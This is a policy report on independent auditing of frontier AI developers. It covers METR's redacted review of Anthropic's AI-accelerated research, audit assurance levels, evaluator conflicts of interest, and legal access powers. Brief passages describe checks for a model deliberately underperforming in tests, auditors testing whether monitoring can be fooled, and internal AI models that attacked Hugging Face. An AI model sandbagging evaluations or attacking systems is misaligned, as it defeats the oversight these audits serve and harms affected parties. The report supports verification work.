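METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | AECI estimates, including for unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
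| Are better methods responsible? | The conclusion that training compute is not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much is due to AI? | The guess of about 80%, interview remarks, the Slack polls | Much of METR's reasoning, according to Cotra |
| Could progress speed up further? | The conclusion that no obvious bottleneck stands in the way | Details of the bottlenecks and the forecasts |

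Readers can dispute the first row because METR published several estimates and explained why they differ. The last row covers what is probably the most important question in the assessment, whether AI research will keep speeding up, but the public has only METR's answer and almost none of the reasoning behind it.

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

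Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. An account of how a leading company doubled its rate of progress would be very valuable to its rivals, and anyone worried about AI research speeding up should not want every developer to read it. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers must rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

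Mowshowitz thinks METR implied that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also said that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. So probably no single redacted document would settle the question. That is a reason to show the material to more people, since another team might well interpret the same numbers differently.

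METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still criticised the redactions in this case, which makes it easier to trust that it did not hold back elsewhere.

### The scope of the redaction right

In October, Anthropic's right to redact seemed to cover only certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as examples of what was too commercially sensitive to publish. Three weeks later, METR wrote in both of its reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

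Both descriptions can be accurate, because the November wording covers what Anthropic was allowed to remove and the October announcement covers what it wanted to protect. The reason Anthropic gave for its actual redactions fits the October description well enough.

Timing may be another part of the answer. METR had been working for about nine weeks when Anthropic announced the new access agreement on 15 October, so older terms may have governed some or all of the assessment. The clearest evidence for this comes from a different METR review, published on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic engaged them before the announcement and that they expect different terms in future.

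Narrower redaction terms might not have changed much here, because a study of how fast a company is improving its models consists largely of compute and training information. Even if Anthropic had been allowed to redact only what the October announcement described, it could still have removed most of METR's best evidence. The same rule would have much less effect on a report about, for example, whether staff read their safety warnings.

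### What the earlier reviews could establish

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research before, with much less to go on.

| METR's work, by date of publication | Main evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over the text | Removed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: risk from automated research, February report | A supplementary document, the survey questions, written answers | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
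| 1 September: Claude Mythos 5.1's research ability | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit the summary | Not stated |
| 20 October: misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| 5 November: speed of Anthropic's research | Internal metrics and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

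The May review found a weakness in Anthropic's evidence using documents alone. In February, Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

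Five of the 16 participants did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. By asking written questions, METR learned that one of the five had never given a direct answer. METR also objected that following up only with the people who gave alarming answers could bias the results, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

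METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic planned to correct its account of the survey, so METR wrote a second version of its review to match. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original.

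Access to withheld text did not always lead to heavy redaction. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage using a fuller version than the public received. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, except where noted, no redacted information had mattered to its conclusions.

By September, METR was getting better data remotely. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) combined Anthropic's 212 scores with ten business days of API access, which included the model's visible reasoning. Anthropic could presumably have sent most of the November numbers remotely too, but the longer stay gave METR time with the people who had produced them. METR could ask what an odd metric meant, hear that one researcher credited AI and another credited hiring, and check those explanations against the records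 of headcount and compute.

It also gave METR evidence about unreleased models. In May, METR could reassure itself by looking at how people were using Opus 4.6. Nobody outside Anthropic was using the unreleased models, so METR could rely only on the company's records and staff.

One advantage of the May review was that readers could follow nearly all of its argument, including the wording of a bad survey question. METR also recommended in May that Anthropic report better leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency over time. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted them.

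## Third-party audits and the independence of auditors

METR's review of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was closer to an audit than to an evaluation, because METR judged whether the evidence behind a company's claim was good enough. An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model finds a working way to break into a computer, while an auditor judges a company's claims and practices against a standard and states how much confidence the evidence supports.

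Suppose a company promises not to release any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. An evaluator could report that the new model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks. An auditor would need that number and would also check whether 12 was above the company's limit, whether staff ran the tests before deciding to release the model, and whether anyone overruled the result. If the company never set a limit, the auditor has nothing to compare the number with.

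The most detailed plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, and 47 co-authors. Some of them work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in more auditing, though they also know the practical problems better than most.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. An auditor might check the safest product while staff use a riskier version with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can become dangerous when software connects them. If a company defends its API well but stores its weights carelessly, a thief can get the model without any of its filters.

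### The four assurance levels

Each of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describes how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model through an API, with filters on or off; the company's written statements | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
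| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; staff not following policy | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
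| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; several independently chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5, supported by OpenAI's answers to a checklist, fits AAL-1 well. Work at this level wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries, but Brundage and colleagues include it because it gives better evidence than a company's own claims.

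These levels don't match the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in the same month. Even AAL-1 typically includes the model's raw output scores, which they reserve for AL3, their highest level. A company that advertises "level 1" testing should therefore say which scale it means.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. METR's work inside Anthropic since October meets many of AAL-2's requirements, including those for length and interviews, while OpenAI's pilots are mostly shorter and narrower. AAL-3 requires that evaluators have the authority to examine anything they like, which neither company has given them.

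The paper's dates for the top two levels, possibly early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, depended on large investments beginning soon. The AAL-4 date looks very optimistic. That level is meant to be good enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China, and it relies on hardware attestation, but the H100's protections don't cover the kind of physical attack a government could mount.

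### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that its model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-1, an auditor tests several versions of the model for three weeks, with and without filters, and finds nothing. The auditor can honestly report only that three weeks of testing with this access produced no evidence of the ability. If the company sent the wrong version, the auditor probably wouldn't notice.

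At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests to check whether staff ran them as described. The auditor also looks inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance and checks statistically whether the tested model matches the public one. These checks should expose a company that ran its hacking test many times and reported only the most reassuring score. The auditor still has to assume that anything left out of the sample resembles what was in it.

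An AAL-3 auditor can also see the company's other models and its major training runs, so the company would struggle to hide a version that is much better at hacking. The finding expires automatically if the model changes significantly. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company is actively trying to cheat and attacks the monitoring system to see whether it can be fooled.

No level can prove that the ability is absent, but the higher levels help reduce doubt about whether the auditor tested the right thing.

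Some invented numbers show how much that doubt can matter. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the model has the ability, and that the tests would find it 90% of the time. There is also a 5% chance that the company supplied a weaker model, by accident or on purpose, which would always pass. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the real model has the ability is:

0.2 × (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) / (0.2 × (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) + 0.8) ≈ 3.5%

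Improving the tests until they catch the ability 99% of the time lowers this probability to about 1.5%. Even perfect tests would leave it at 1.2%, because the auditor might be testing the wrong model. If the auditor were certain of having the right model, the 99% test would leave only 0.25%. Once the tests are good enough, checking the model's identity therefore reduces the probability more than writing harder hacking tasks does.

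### Access and evidence

After AI companies promised in September 2026 to give evaluators access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful. The distinction in the title is a good one, because a company can truthfully announce that auditors had access to its internal systems, but the announcement alone gives the public almost no evidence about whether the company's claims are true.

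A clean report is weak evidence if the auditor was rushed and looked only where the company pointed. An auditor with the same access can provide much stronger evidence by taking enough time, choosing their own samples and knowing what a failure would look like. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors set their own measures rather than just check the ones the company picked. It also recommends that they count a refusal of access against the company when the company gives no good reason, as financial auditors do. This goes further than the right of Apollo and Transluce to report refusals.

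METR's May review, which relied on documents and written answers, shows that modest access can produce good evidence. But however clever its methods, METR could not have found out from outside the company how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving.

### AEF-1 and other guidance

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and dates the forum's first standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling a third-party evaluation independent and comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

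*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the main rules on independence: the company under evaluation must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. One item on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or one of its direct competitors.

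METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 included the AEF-1 checklist and used it for all four companies. This is an improvement on four private contracts that nobody can compare. But evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves, and a completed checklist gives no information about issues it leaves out.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which over 100 people had signed when it came out on 18 September. The signatories want companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board, and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report.

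A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an AI industry body, had described outside assessment in milder terms. In its account of member firms' practices, internal teams first assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. "Where appropriate", outsiders can confirm the results, add an independent method or supply expertise that the company lacks.

That qualification gives companies a lot of discretion. A company may reasonably decide against hiring an outside biologist for a minor update. But if the company alone decides when outside assessment is appropriate, it can exclude the claims it is least sure about. The industry account describes help with the company's own risk assessment, whereas an audit is supposed to help people who don't trust that assessment.

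Government institutes have focused on measurement. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice guidance. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. NAAIMES (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The UK AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare.

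Comparable measurements would help auditors a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how misleading a score can be when there is no agreed method of measurement. But even with better measurements, auditors would have to judge whether a company acted on its results.

### Jobs, shares and former employers

An evaluator can complete AEF-1's checklist honestly and still have a serious conflict of interest. In a fictional example from Bak-Coleman, Andy co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluation organisation. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

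The story is exaggerated, but the employment question does have a gap. It covers only people who work for the company while they evaluate it, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer for next month. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman also gives real cases. One member of METR's Frontier Risk Report team had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies in the report, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention this. A consultant who had worked for OpenAI on AI persuasion risks and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o.

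In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer about simultaneous employment was "No", even though one team member had discussed a job with the company. METR disclosed and handled that conflict fairly well, but AEF-1 contributed little to that.

None of these cases shows that anybody softened a finding. The field is small, and many people who know how frontier companies train their models learned it by working at one, so a ban on former employees would probably make audits worse. But adding "in the past four years" to a checklist question would be easy. For people with closer ties, a sensible compromise is the rule American heart specialists use when writing medical guidelines, which lets a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

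A subtler problem arises when a competitor of the audited company owns part of the auditor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake wouldn't by itself bar the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment could make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI instead of too kind, which would be just as bad for a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's claims are true.

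### Payment, future access and publication

The company under audit would usually pay for the audit, and it can switch auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that AAL-2 auditors spread their revenue across clients, and that someone other than the audited company pay at AAL-3. Spreading revenue is hard with so few frontier companies. If six companies needed audits, even an auditor that worked equally for all six would get about 17% of its income from each, and few businesses would willingly lose that much over one harsh report.

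Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Transluce can avoid company fees, but they then depend on donors, who may have their own interests. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. A donor with shares in Anthropic probably has less influence over a report than Anthropic would as a paying client, but readers should be able to judge that for themselves.

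A company can also influence an audit by choosing the people who carry it out. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team. It has a good reason to screen out a spy or someone about to join a rival, but a company that can reject people without stating its grounds could also exclude a well-informed critic. One remedy would be to require the company to give a written reason for each rejection and to let the evaluator publish the number of rejections.

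Dependence on future access is harder to fix, because it affects even auditors who take no money. An evaluator that loses access to a frontier company becomes much less useful, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access. Disclosure doesn't remove that pressure. A long contract that the company can't cancel over an unwelcome finding would help more, since the auditor could publish several reports before worrying about renewal. This is a strong argument for AAL-3's multi-year engagements, besides the extra evidence they would produce.

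Publication rights determine how much of an audit the public sees. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redactions only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's November reports is much broader.

Even a contract that permits no redactions could let a company withdraw before publication without anyone outside learning that it took part. Suppose that 6 of 20 assessments find serious problems and half of those 6 companies withdraw. The public then sees 17 reports, of which 3 describe serious problems. The problem rate appears to be 18% rather than 30%, even though everything published is true. Announcing each assessment when it begins would make withdrawals visible. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced their main engagements with embedded evaluators,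 so it would be much harder for them to abandon one unnoticed.

### The Accenture partnership

On 18 September, the same day as the forum's letter, Anthropic announced that it would work with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) described both companies as "committing" the money, which is slightly stronger than Anthropic's wording.

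Accenture and Anthropic already do a lot of business together. TechInformed reported that they formed a joint business group to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture also planned to give Claude Code to tens of thousands of its developers, and the two companies agreed to invest together in a center to promote the use of Claude, according to Anthropic. The letter's signatories wrote that embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate, a condition Accenture seems unlikely to meet.

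The best argument for the arrangement is that Accenture has skills and staff the field badly needs. It knows how large organisations use AI, and it has far more people than METR, which had only six to send to Anthropic. Accenture is also big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, while a small evaluator that depends on access might not be.

Apart from anything Anthropic might pay it, Accenture also has a conflict of interest because it earns money by helping clients adopt AI, including Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could hurt its own sales. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it both audited and advised the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

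Accenture's work could still be very useful if it produces tests that others can repeat, since readers could then check the results without having to trust Accenture. Its judgment should carry much less weight when the evidence has to stay secret, because readers then have little else to rely on. Anthropic itself said there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

A shortage of money doesn't seem to be the main problem. Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year. If a continuous AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, putting two separate auditors inside each of six companies would cost $60 million a year, or 15% of the $400 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and training new auditors would cost extra, but the money would fund a lot of independent auditing if someone other than the two partners decided how to spend it.

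### Pooled funding

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single independent body to handle accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by AI companies or by vendors those companies select. This is a fair description of most of the deeper work but not of all testing, since government institutes also test models and ARC Prize runs its own benchmark.

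A shared audit fund could charge every frontier company a fee based on what it spends on training, then choose and pay an accredited auditor for each company. A company unhappy with its auditor couldn't hire a more lenient one, and the auditor wouldn't lose income by publishing unfavorable findings.

The company would still control the building and the logs, so it could refuse the assigned auditor or answer the auditor's questions slowly. Pooled funding therefore removes the pressure that comes from payment, but auditors would still depend on the company for access. Pooled funding would need to be backed by contracts or laws that oblige companies to cooperate.

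A voluntary pool would also put the cost on the companies that joined, while a less careful rival saved its money and made the same claims. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. That would give companies that want government customers a commercial reason to take part.

Another funding plan, published by Tech Policy Press, is modelled on Germany's TÜV organisations, which grew out of steam boiler inspection. It calls for trusted inspectors to be in place before the first AI disaster. The comparison is limited because engineers can calculate how much pressure a boiler should withstand, whereas nobody has an equivalent figure for a frontier model. But an auditor can check whether a company's own statements are true without first settling how safe AI ought to be, and this would cover most of the capability claims that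 outsiders can't check today.

Auditors also need oversight. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a company that sells AI assurance asks who audits the AI auditors, a question made urgent by US government deadlines that are pushing companies to hire them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. The European Union's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

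A central body could still become too close to the industry, or approve auditors who do only superficial checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This concern has some basis, because Brundage and colleagues include evidence that developers could use in court among the benefits of audits. After an accident, a company could point to a clean AAL-1 report even if the auditor had spent three weeks on a different version of the model. Printing the assurance level, the exact version and an expiry date on the first page of every report would make that defence much harder to use.

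## Legal powers to obtain access

An auditor can record a company's refusal but can't force it to open its files. Almost every access arrangement in use by 2026 depended on the company's consent. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Altman's public promise of employee-like access made a refusal embarrassing for OpenAI, but it gave outsiders no obvious legal claim. Only an authority with legal powers can gain access without the company's consent. For frontier models, the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, has the strongest such power.

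| Regime | Who gets access | What they can see | Who learns the results | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, such as METR's with Anthropic | Evaluators the company accepts | Whatever the contract covers | The public, after redactions | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | An auditor hired by the company | Left open | Left open | None announced |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The US government | Models up to 30 days before release | The government | None in the order itself |
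| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators chosen by the company | "Appropriate" access | Mainly the company and the Commission | No direct fine |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Potentially everything employees can see | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK parliamentary committee | Members of Parliament | Papers it asks for | The committee, and the public if it publishes them | Contempt of Parliament, which rarely has consequences |
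| EU Digital Services Act (online platforms and search engines) | Researchers vetted by a national regulator | The platform's data | The public | Up to 6% of worldwide annual sales |

### The Commission's power to inspect a model

The EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. The Commission can do this if a company's documents don't show whether the company is following the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

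The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company could have spent months arguing that this didn't cover weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, removes most of that doubt by listing weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. Access can extend to everything the company's employees can access. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

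On paper, the Commission can demand more access than Anthropic or OpenAI has offered its evaluators. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission couldn't demand weights just to check a benchmark score. But it can set a deadline and a minimum speed, which stops a company from complying by offering an API too slow to be useful.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record its tests, as far as the evaluation requires. ARC Prize had no such power when Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts sent to Fable 5, so it had to give up its verified test.

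The company also does not choose the evaluators. It can object that an expert lacks independence, but the Commission decides, looking at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. OpenAI, by contrast, approves every member of Transluce's team.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales (about 11 days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would hurt, but a company hiding something more damaging might decide to pay. In urgent cases the Commission can go further and keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, provided there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the law.

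The biggest gap may be internal models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to inspect a model it uses only internally, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The Commission might answer that an early checkpoint is part of a model the company later released, but that argument fails if the company never releases the model.

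The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any use of these powers by early December 2026. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, because the rules were only four months old and don't require the Commission to announce an evaluation.

### Objections to the March draft

The Commission had published a draft on 12 March and taken comments for four weeks (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, 2026). *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the broad access but asked for changes, few of which the Commission made.

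| Uuk's request | Adopted rules |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests | Included |
| Experts wait 12 months before joining an AI developer | Not included |
| Longer evaluations for riskier models | The Commission sets the time in each case |
| Access to versions without safety measures | Not named, but companies can't impose limits that seriously get in the way |
| Published summaries of findings | Not included |
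| A way for independent researchers to submit evidence | Not included |

The last two rows matter most for outside scientists. The Commission could find that a company's claim about its model was false and never tell anyone outside government. Its experts have to keep business secrets, so they probably couldn't publish the evidence.

But the company has less control over secrecy than Anthropic had over METR's report. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify each claimed secret, document by document, and describe whatever it wants to remove. Otherwise, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company time to object. These rules would be a good model for voluntary contracts, which have allowed redactions simply because information was "non-public".

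### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks. They are exempt in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or when they have searched and found no qualified evaluator.

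The Code does not define "appropriate" access, so a company that reads the term more narrowly than Charnock and colleagues do could offer these evaluators very little. The evaluators could cite the July rules in response. If the Commission thinks an evaluation may need weights or employee-level access, a company can hardly maintain that an API is always enough. The company could fairly reply that the Commission's experts work under stricter secrecy rules than a visiting academic would.

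The Code offers more after release. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and a helpful-only version where these exist. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish what they find, which gives those evaluators much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. But the company still chooses among the applicants, and a scientist it rejects would have no obvious way to make it reconsider.

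### The June order and the White House Accord

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could get access to top models up to 30 days before release. That maximum is about 21 working days, just above the 20 that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement.

In practice, the government has had more leverage than the word "voluntary" suggests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, from October 2026, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These events may well make companies more reluctant to refuse access to federal testers.

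This pressure helps the government learn about models but does little for anyone else. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outside scientists therefore can't judge the tests or their results.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

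The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the six companies then accepted:

| By the end of | Each company should have |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Its own safety monitoring team; an outside auditor; a public plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for the controls; if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

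Somewhat oddly, the auditors could start work a month before there are any minimum standards to judge the companies against. The standards are also internal, so a company could set itself an easy one and pass. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The deadlines also leave open how much an auditor sees and whether the public gets a report. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for work at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme. It could also hire a firm it does a lot of other business with, as Anthropic does with Accenture.

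A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would risk such action. But Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

### State laws and lawsuits

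California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the Act doesn't give outsiders a right to test anything.

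A developer could presumably comply by stating that no outside evaluators were involved. Even that would be useful, since readers often can't tell how much outside testing a model has had.

California's law helps with verification in two other ways. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so some capability claims now carry legal risk for the company making them. It also lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they have to publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the unredacted versions for five years, so a later investigator could ask for them.

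The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in annual sales takes in that much about every 13 minutes, so the state's attorney general will have to rely mostly on bad publicity to deter violations.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a broadly similar approach. Federal law could override both. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal to pre-empt state AI laws. The proposal was not in force when AGORA collected it in July.

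A lawsuit can give outsiders much deeper access to a company than either state law. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, Duball reports. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over relevant logs and messages, and they can hire scientists to analyse them. Courts often keep such material confidential at first, but evidence used at trial usually becomes public. However, someone has to be harmed before anyone can sue, and the analysis is limited to questions that matter to the case.

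### The request for METR's unredacted report

British MPs had been considering legal duties for AI companies since the Hugging Face attack. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked whether safety testing before release should be mandatory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

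On 27 November, the business committee's chair asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White repeated the company's reason for the redactions and added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

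The chair replied the same day in a letter of the same title, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic says it worries that rivals would learn how to speed up their research, but they would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. A leak is possible because the law protects MPs from being sued over what they say in Parliament, so Anthropic couldn't count on a non-disclosure agreement to keep a determined MP quiet. A reading room with no phones or copies would remove most of that risk. The committee could also appoint a scientist as its adviser, who would be the first person without an Anthropic contract to check METR's reasoning independently.

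If Anthropic refuses again, the committee can formally order it to produce the report. Commons committees have the power to "send for persons, papers and records", but the House hasn't fined anyone since 1666. When Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, refused to give evidence to a committee, the House found him in contempt and admonished him in 2019, which had no practical consequences for him. The power works better on someone who is nearby and worried about the consequences of refusing. In 2018 another committee obtained internal Facebook documents by threatening an American businessman who had them with him in London.

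The British government's own testers are in a similar position. In *USA*, a written exchange between the MPs Reed and Elmore (2026), the government gave an assurance on 3 December that AISI still tests the most capable models before release. The answer refers to AISI's strong relationships with developers but mentions no legal right to test. Despite those relationships, the White House had asked companies to hold back models in September.

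### The Digital Services Act's right for researchers

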